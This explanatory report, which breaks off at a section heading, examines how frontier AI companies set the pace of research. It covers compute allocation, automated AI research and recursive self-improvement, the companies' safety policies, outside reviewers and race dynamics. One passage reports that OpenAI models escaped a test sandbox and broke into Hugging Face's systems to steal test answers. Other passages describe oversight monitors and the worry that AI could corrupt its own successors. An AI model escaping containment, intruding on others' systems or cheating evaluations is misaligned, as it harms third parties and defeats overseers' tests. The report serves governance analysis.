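# Who sets the pace of AI research inside AI companies, and what role outside experts have

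## What it means to set the pace of AI research

Frontier AI companies are the handful of firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The pace of research at such a company is how fast it improves its models' capabilities, whether or not it releases the models. The company's managers and researchers set that pace, mostly through decisions about computers, staff and experiments. The pace has become a public question mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

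### Research and releases

A company's pace of research can differ from its pace of product launches, but the public sees the launches and can easily mistake one for the other. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before customers did. Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that its only product would be a safe AI system far beyond human ability. Under that plan, the company could do years of research without releasing anything.

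Releases can also slow down while research goes on. In the summer of 2026, US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of one model, and Anthropic suspended two others for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such orders control who may use a finished model but do not limit work on its successor.

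### The decisions that set the pace

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses AI in its own research, says that people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". These responsibilities involve five fairly concrete decisions.

Setting the pace of AI research partly means deciding how to divide computing power. A company has a limited number of AI chips, and a chip that is answering customers' questions cannot train the next model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists the main competing uses: pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data; reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success; other research, such as designing experiments; and serving customers. Setting the pace also means choosing what to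 research. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but it gives priority to automating AI research.

In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its newest model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline, so the total hardly changed. Restricting one model may therefore slow that model without slowing the company much. OpenAI similarly concluded from its own figures that computing power under new controls will flow to other uses.

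Someone also has to decide when a large training run starts and whether it continues. Such a run uses many chips for weeks or months. Pachocki describes these runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, so whoever approves one commits the chips before anyone knows exactly how capable the model will be.

The company also chooses how many AI agents work on research and how closely people supervise them. These systems carry out long tasks on their own, writing and running code. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents still needed help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Supervision takes time, so a company can gain speed by checking less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports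 that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, where an automated reviewer now also reads proposed changes. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that had got past human engineers and caused incidents on its website.

Hiring is the most familiar of the five. In late July 2026, LinkedIn listed about 10,500 employees at OpenAI, 10,200 at Google DeepMind and 5,600 at Anthropic. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the count. These rough totals include all staff, not only researchers. Economists usually assume that twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Headcount also becomes a poorer guide to the pace of research as AI agents do more of the work.

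The last decision is when to deploy a new model internally, which means using it in the company's own work, including before or without public release. The date matters because the new model can then begin to speed up work on the next one. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can deploy a model internally before adding the safeguards that customers' versions have, and that it has less commercial reason to add them because no customers would complain. An internal system might also have permission to alter the code that trains its successor. The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative because companies publish little about internal use.

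### Automated research and the feedback loop

Automated AI R&D (research and development) means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It comes in degrees. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it hopes to have an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

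AI research can become a loop, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on.

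To take invented numbers, suppose a company needs twelve months to build each new model and spends half of that time writing and fixing code. If the first model makes coding ten times faster, the six months of coding shrink to about eighteen days, and the second model arrives after 6.6 months. If the second model codes a hundred times faster than people, the third still takes just over six months, because running the training, choosing experiments, and checking results take as long as before. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that have not become faster cap the speed of the whole. For the loop to keep shortening the cycle, AI has to take over choosing experiments and checking results too, and the company again decides whether to let it.

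Writers disagree about how much the term should cover. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and adds that this has not happened. Ord includes cases in which people still do nearly all the work. The broader sense is more useful here because it covers the weak loops that, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), are arguably already running. But it also makes it easy to slip from one claim to a much larger one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can assist research, and better AI can assist it more, without the process ever becoming able to sustain itself.

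What would make the loop sustain itself? *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where each gain in AI's research ability yields enough extra productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Ord works through a simple equation for the same contest:

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. If r equals 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If r is below 1, growth is slower. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and A would become infinite by a fixed date. In a version where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently it uses them, r = 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, so r is above 1 only if λ is larger than β.

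Nobody expects a real curve to reach infinity, and Ord shows that runaway growth is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. The equation leaves out the generation time, his term for the time needed to go once around the loop. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, progress may be very fast but cannot follow the runaway curve. Training runs, human checks and making new chips all take time, so a company's decisions about training runs and human checks directly affect how sharply progress can accelerate.

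### Why speed is a safety question

Ord's main worry is that the loop would probably accelerate AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. A single AI system with harmful aims could corrupt all its successors if it worked on them. IFP adds that automation may reduce human oversight even where it does not speed up research much.

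On the other side, automated researchers can also work on safety, and Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Anthropic has some evidence that automated researchers can help. It had AI agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend). Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while the agents closed 97 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The disagreement is therefore about whether safety research will speed up as much as everything else, and OpenAI itself warns that nobody can assume it will.

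In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment while the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models was a research prototype it never intended to release, so the debate had to cover more than which products are safe to sell. Within days, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing research if necessary.

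The employees called this pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of research, without stopping it, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. OpenAI did this on a small scale in response to the incident, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while other research continued. IFP finds the term vague and proposes a more exact meaning. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and at what level, and a company that exceeded that level would have an incentive to move chips and staff into safety research or into wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster under that scheme than they do today. A company could also target the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, instead of the overall speed, for instance by keeping its newest model out of AI research while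 its other work continued.

### Kinds of outsider

If the pace matters to people outside the company, some of them may want to help set it. But the phrase "outside expert" covers people in very different positions.

| Outsider | Role | Hold over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Gives expert advice on request | None; the company may ignore the advice |
| Reviewer | Examines a particular model, report or incident and gives a judgement | Mainly publicity, if the terms allow the reviewer to publish |
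| Embedded evaluator | Belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the company, with access close to an employee's | Usually the same as a reviewer's, with a much closer view |
| Auditor | Checks the company's conduct against a fixed standard | Depends on who requires the audit and what follows from a failure |
| Outside director | Sits on the board without being an employee | A vote on the matters that reach the board |
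| Regulator | Applies the law on behalf of a government | Legal powers, which may include fines or orders |

One person's position can fit two rows. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to post staff inside frontier AI companies. These staff would see roughly what an embedded evaluator sees, but they would work for the government. Pachocki would go further and make the companies' voluntary safety rules mandatory, and have auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce them.

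These arrangements differ in what the outsider can see and what the outsider can decide. An outsider may see the division of chips, the plans for the next training run, the agents' work, the models in internal use, or only a report that the company has written. An embedded evaluator may see nearly everything and have no say, while a director with a vote may see only the papers that managers send to the board. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to assess what its models had done. They were to publish their own findings and the terms of their work. OpenAI said their assessment would "inform" the company's technical report, but its statement gave them no say over when training resumed.

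## How companies formally decide how fast to go

A company's formal rules for stopping or continuing research are mostly in its frontier safety policy, a published document that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three policies, found that all of them set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's policy still contains an instruction to halt, but Anthropic now promises to delay mainly in situations that depend on its competitors. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

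The rules are easiest to compare by how they handle a worrying result from a test of a new model, when the company has to choose whether to pause, keep training the model, or expand the programme as planned. OpenAI faced this choice with Astra in August 2026.

### The procedure at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In general, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it and stricter security while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

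Staff first run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of managers from across OpenAI. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests, which may involve outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report and judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough.

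The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. It can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can review them and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the leadership does not need the committee's approval before going ahead, so the board may intervene only after training has continued.

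On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on cybersecurity tests, it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. At that level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the partial slowdown that followed. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Some of Astra's training and testing continued under the strictest security rules. Many other Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could bring them up to the same standard, and safety research took priority. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path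 to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

Whether this was the halt that the framework requires depends on whether OpenAI had by then specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judges that too. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on August 18, eleven days after its warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the rewrite to its models approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly drawn up in 2023. The August announcement does not identify who ordered the pause or mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI followed its formal decision process as written.

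Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have acted on the Critical threshold earlier. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that the internal model involved appeared to meet the Critical criteria for hacking. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, read the criteria the same way. The framework gives people outside the company no way to demand a ruling.

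OpenAI has also added a much faster procedure for pausing individual training runs and tests. Automated monitors now watch training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. They alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can do this without waiting for a committee, but their power to pause work does not cover the plan for the next model.

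OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

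### The procedure at Anthropic

A similar result at Anthropic would involve different people and a different kind of document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, centers on a Risk Report, a written argument about how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months.

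Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company will "usually" also ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They then send the report and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

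If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, either from sabotage by the AI or from automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can keep using the model during that time. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally between reports still appear reasonable.

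Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development decisions, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. These duties can conflict, but Anthropic provides some protection. Staff can report a violation to someone else, and if the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a summary of all violation reports every quarter.

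The most distinctive part of Anthropic's arrangement is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced it in 2023 and gave it the power to elect some of the board's members, rising over time to a majority. The Trust probably influences research most indirectly, through its choice of directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The scaling policy adds some direct powers. The Trust receives regular briefings on model training and risks. Since April 2026, it can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

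Anthropic may argue that its models add little risk because other companies' models would create similar dangers anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report before the executives can go ahead. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, so the executives may have some control over when this approval is required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that Risk Reports also let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

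Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on paper, committing Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model past its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of that kind, and Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

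Both commitments depend on knowledge of other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. It also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the choice with its executives.

### The procedure at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case to show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. This requirement originally applied to public launches, but in September 2025 the company extended it, in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach advanced levels in machine-learning research.

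A worrying result would therefore delay a launch or wide internal use until a governance body inside Google accepted the safety case. The safety case is required for using the model but not for training it, so researchers could in principle keep improving the model in the meantime. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal councils, both led by senior managers, that deal with such questions. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews research and projects against Google's principles for AI.

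### The thresholds for automated research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, but they define it differently and attach different consequences to it.

| Policy and level | Threshold | What crossing it requires | What the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An effect like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls | Research and internal use can continue under those controls |
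| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Research, and with it internal use and release |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" of progress | Ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, and Risk Reports that go to outside review | Nothing automatically; research and deployment wait only in the two situations involving competitors |
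| Google DeepMind, machine-learning R&D | Models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, or could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI at comparable cost | A safety case | Release and large-scale internal use |

Only OpenAI's Critical level directly restricts research, and its threshold is hard to meet. The framework's example of the faster pace is a new generation of model every four weeks. The trend must last several months before it counts, and a company that waited three months to confirm it would have built about three more generations by then. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and relies on the "superhuman research-scientist" test for earlier warning. An essay posted online, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework does not explain how such an agent would differ from today's systems, which already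 outperform people at some narrow tasks. It also objects that OpenAI never defined the safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. This matters because the halt lasts until those safeguards are specified.

Anthropic sets a lower figure for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the rate of progress. In the company's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate, two normal years of progress happen in one, and the scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to double the rate of progress.

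The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, so that still greater acceleration seems likely. A company progressing at three times its old rate might meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's, though the two companies measure progress differently.

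Anthropic changed this definition in July 2026, after discussing a difficult case. Suppose AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall rate of progress is constant or falling, perhaps because new ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because the two forces may keep offsetting each other. The threshold is meant to identify the point where recursive self-improvement takes off, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define. AI could therefore do a very large share of the company's research without triggering this test, although Anthropic would still have to apply the separate test of whether its models could replace all its researchers.

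### Who can waive or rewrite the rules

Companies largely set these rules themselves, and the people the rules constrain have considerable power over them. At OpenAI, leadership can accept remaining risk in a particular case. The company can also lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on changes to the framework itself, leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

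Anthropic requires more agreement to change its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. The trustees can give their views but cannot veto a change. The company must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the date the change takes effect, so the public can see how often the rules change. Anthropic issued five versions, 3.0 to 3.4, between February and July 2026.

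The law has added to these procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies mainly to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model could get around human oversight. OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The document does not name who gives that approval, and it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on deployment decisions. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them within 30 days of the update.

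### Where outside experts come in

Under OpenAI's written procedure, the company decides whether to involve outside experts. It may ask them to test a model's capabilities, try to defeat its safeguards, or comment on the evidence presented to the Safety Advisory Group. Under the legal framework, too, OpenAI "may" seek outside advice. Any expert opinion becomes part of the evidence the group considers, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

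According to the online essay on OpenAI's red line, the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, listed an outside evaluator for every tracked category except self-improvement. Outside organisations, including government institutes, had tested the model's biological and hacking capabilities. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company has a commercial interest in the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that brings four outside organisations, including METR, into the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

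Anthropic requires outside review in one case. At least one outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, except for redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. They assess the reasoning, recommend ways to reduce risk, and say whether Anthropic has withheld too much from the public. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

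Under the policy, a reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income or reputation.

These are fairly strong conditions for an honest opinion, but the opinion comes late. After the chief executive and the officer approve the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and within a week of that to the reviewers, who have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier, so that the board and the Trust have the comments before their own review, but the reviewers still could not stop a training run.

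### Scores for the written rules

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies with practice in industries where failures can kill people. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four areas: how the company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and governs the whole process. The governance criteria cover who makes decisions, who challenges them, and what auditors and the board do.

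The overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of clear capability thresholds for pausing development, which is directly relevant to the pace of research. The scores cover only written policies, so a company could score well while ignoring its own rules, or score badly while being careful in practice. The results also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added Risk Reports and outside review but weakened its commitment to pause.

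### The proposal for internal auditors

Written rules are of limited use if the board hears about them only from the executives who apply them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed in 2023 that frontier AI companies set up an internal audit function, as banks and other large firms do. Its employees check whether the company's risk management works. They report directly to the board, usually through an audit committee, and are organisationally independent of senior management.

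In a case like Astra's, internal auditors could check whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen all the important test results, whether the paused workloads had really stopped, and whether the new safeguards worked as described. They would give their findings to the board without first clearing them with the chief executive. Schuett also suggests the auditors could receive whistleblower complaints. Because they are employees, they might see confidential material that a company would hesitate to show an outside reviewer.

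Schuett acknowledges that internal audits have several limits. They create friction and take up staff time. Senior managers may win influence over the auditors, who work in the same company and may depend on it for their careers. The auditors also need to be able to recognise bad practices, which is difficult in a field with few settled standards. Even a very good audit would only show the board whether the company's process was sound. It would not set the pace of research, and a board that wanted more speed could ignore it.

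Anthropic regularly reviews its own compliance with its scaling policy, and about once a year it commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside check does not assess whether the decisions were good. The policy does not require the internal or outside reviewers to report directly to the board.

### What the policies leave out

The published policies cover only a few of the decisions that set the pace of research. They address internal deployment to varying degrees, and OpenAI's policy can stop development of a particular model. Below the thresholds, none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. They do not set how many AI agents may work on research or how much of the agents' work a person has to check, and they do not normally require the board to approve the start of a large training run.

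The largest omission is computing power. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for providing the resources to carry out the *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether its policy has enough resources. Neither document reserves a minimum share of chips for safety work or identifies who divides the rest between training, experiments and customers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Axios reported that the company was also increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, but its executives could reverse that increase without breaking any published rule.

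The gap also affects what happens after a restriction. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, nothing in the framework governed where researchers moved the freed chips. The board's committee can ask for a report on how the company divides its computing power, but the leadership has no standing duty to provide one.

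## How rivals, investors and staff affect the pace

Executives at frontier AI companies can slow research long before a safety policy requires it. They may decide not to, because a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals and lose customers, investors and researchers to them. Some people in these groups, especially senior researchers, also press for caution. On one day in September 2026, leaders of four rival companies publicly supported a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their work, but the companies have not agreed on a common limit.

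### The race between companies

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the problem. Suppose two companies, A and B, are about equally advanced. Each can pace its research, which is slower but leaves time for safety work, or it can race. The numbers below are invented. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

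| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing, because racing puts it in the lead. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

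Verification can solve it if the companies can respond to what they find. Suppose the payoffs in the table apply every month, twelve months of the race remain, and both companies have agreed to pace. If A secretly races, it gets 4 a month until B notices and starts racing too, and 1 a month after that. If B notices after two months, A ends up with 2 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 18, compared with 12 × 3 = 36 for keeping the agreement. A gains by cheating only if it stays hidden for more than eight months. When only three months remain, A gains if it stays hidden for just over two. Checks would therefore have to become faster as the companies approached whatever they regarded as the finish. The agreement might also break down sooner if each company expected the other to cheat near the end.

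Racing alone may be less attractive than the table assumes, because an AI system that escaped control could harm its own developer too. If A's payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, A prefers to pace when B paces and to race when B races. A then does better by pacing whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to pace. Verification would help even without a threat of retaliation, and public statements might too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees. Schulman wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

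Outsiders can't easily tell which set of payoffs the executives believe in, because a company that planned to race in secret would also say it wanted to pace. Its product launches wouldn't show which it believed either. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), therefore calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. These evaluators would reassure a rival only if the rival could learn what they had found.

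The AI race involves more than two companies, and the leads are short. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

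An agreement also becomes less attractive if a serious competitor stays out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a coordinated slowdown. According to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the Financial Times, he thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to make AI safe. He doesn't object to independent evaluation, but he rejects a common pace and common rules for the whole industry. If Meta raced while its competitors paced themselves, those competitors would be in the position of company A in the top right of the table.

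The table leaves out partial slowdowns, which set a company back less than full ones. A company can sometimes pause its riskiest project without losing much speed overall, as OpenAI found when it restricted Astra. This helps explain why companies have slowed some work without waiting for rivals.

### The lead over China

A similar problem arises between countries. Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI on their own only as much as US companies' lead over Chinese ones allows. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes his warning that if they slow "by more than this amount", projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. Anthropic had already argued in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI, and called computing power the most important ingredient.

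Suppose, for example, that US companies are six months ahead, and Chinese developers progress as fast as the US companies would have without pacing. If the US companies work at half speed, Chinese developers catch up after twelve months. At three-quarters speed, they catch up after twenty-four. In both cases, the US companies are by then six months behind where they would have been at full speed. They can spread the delay out or take it all at once, but if it exceeds their lead, they fall behind. In practice the limit may be looser, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down somewhat.

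Six months may not be enough. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for alignment research. If the American lead is shorter than that, gaining the time would require China's cooperation, which Amodei proposes to seek. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the kinds of agreement he has in mind. He thinks the most feasible is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

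Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be far too short. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. It doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people. Because the American lead is far shorter than the time needed, the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He and Lifland mainly disagree about how long alignment will take, which nobody can yet measure well.

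Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the US lead over China in months understates the American advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly speeds up progress, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments at once. It can also run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. The United States could therefore give up some of its research lead and still have a large advantage.

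The argument depends on that advantage lasting, but Parrack notes that export controls on chips might stop working, or China might combine its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart. If four American companies split the country's computing power equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a Chinese project that used all of China's. American companies might then need to cooperate more closely to slow down safely.

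The value of a lead in AI is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors.

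These arguments are about how much the whole American industry can slow down. They are a much weaker reason for a single company to refuse a short delay, because other American companies would carry on and China would not take the lead over the United States. Competition from those companies is probably the more important constraint on a delay of a few weeks.

### Investors and customers

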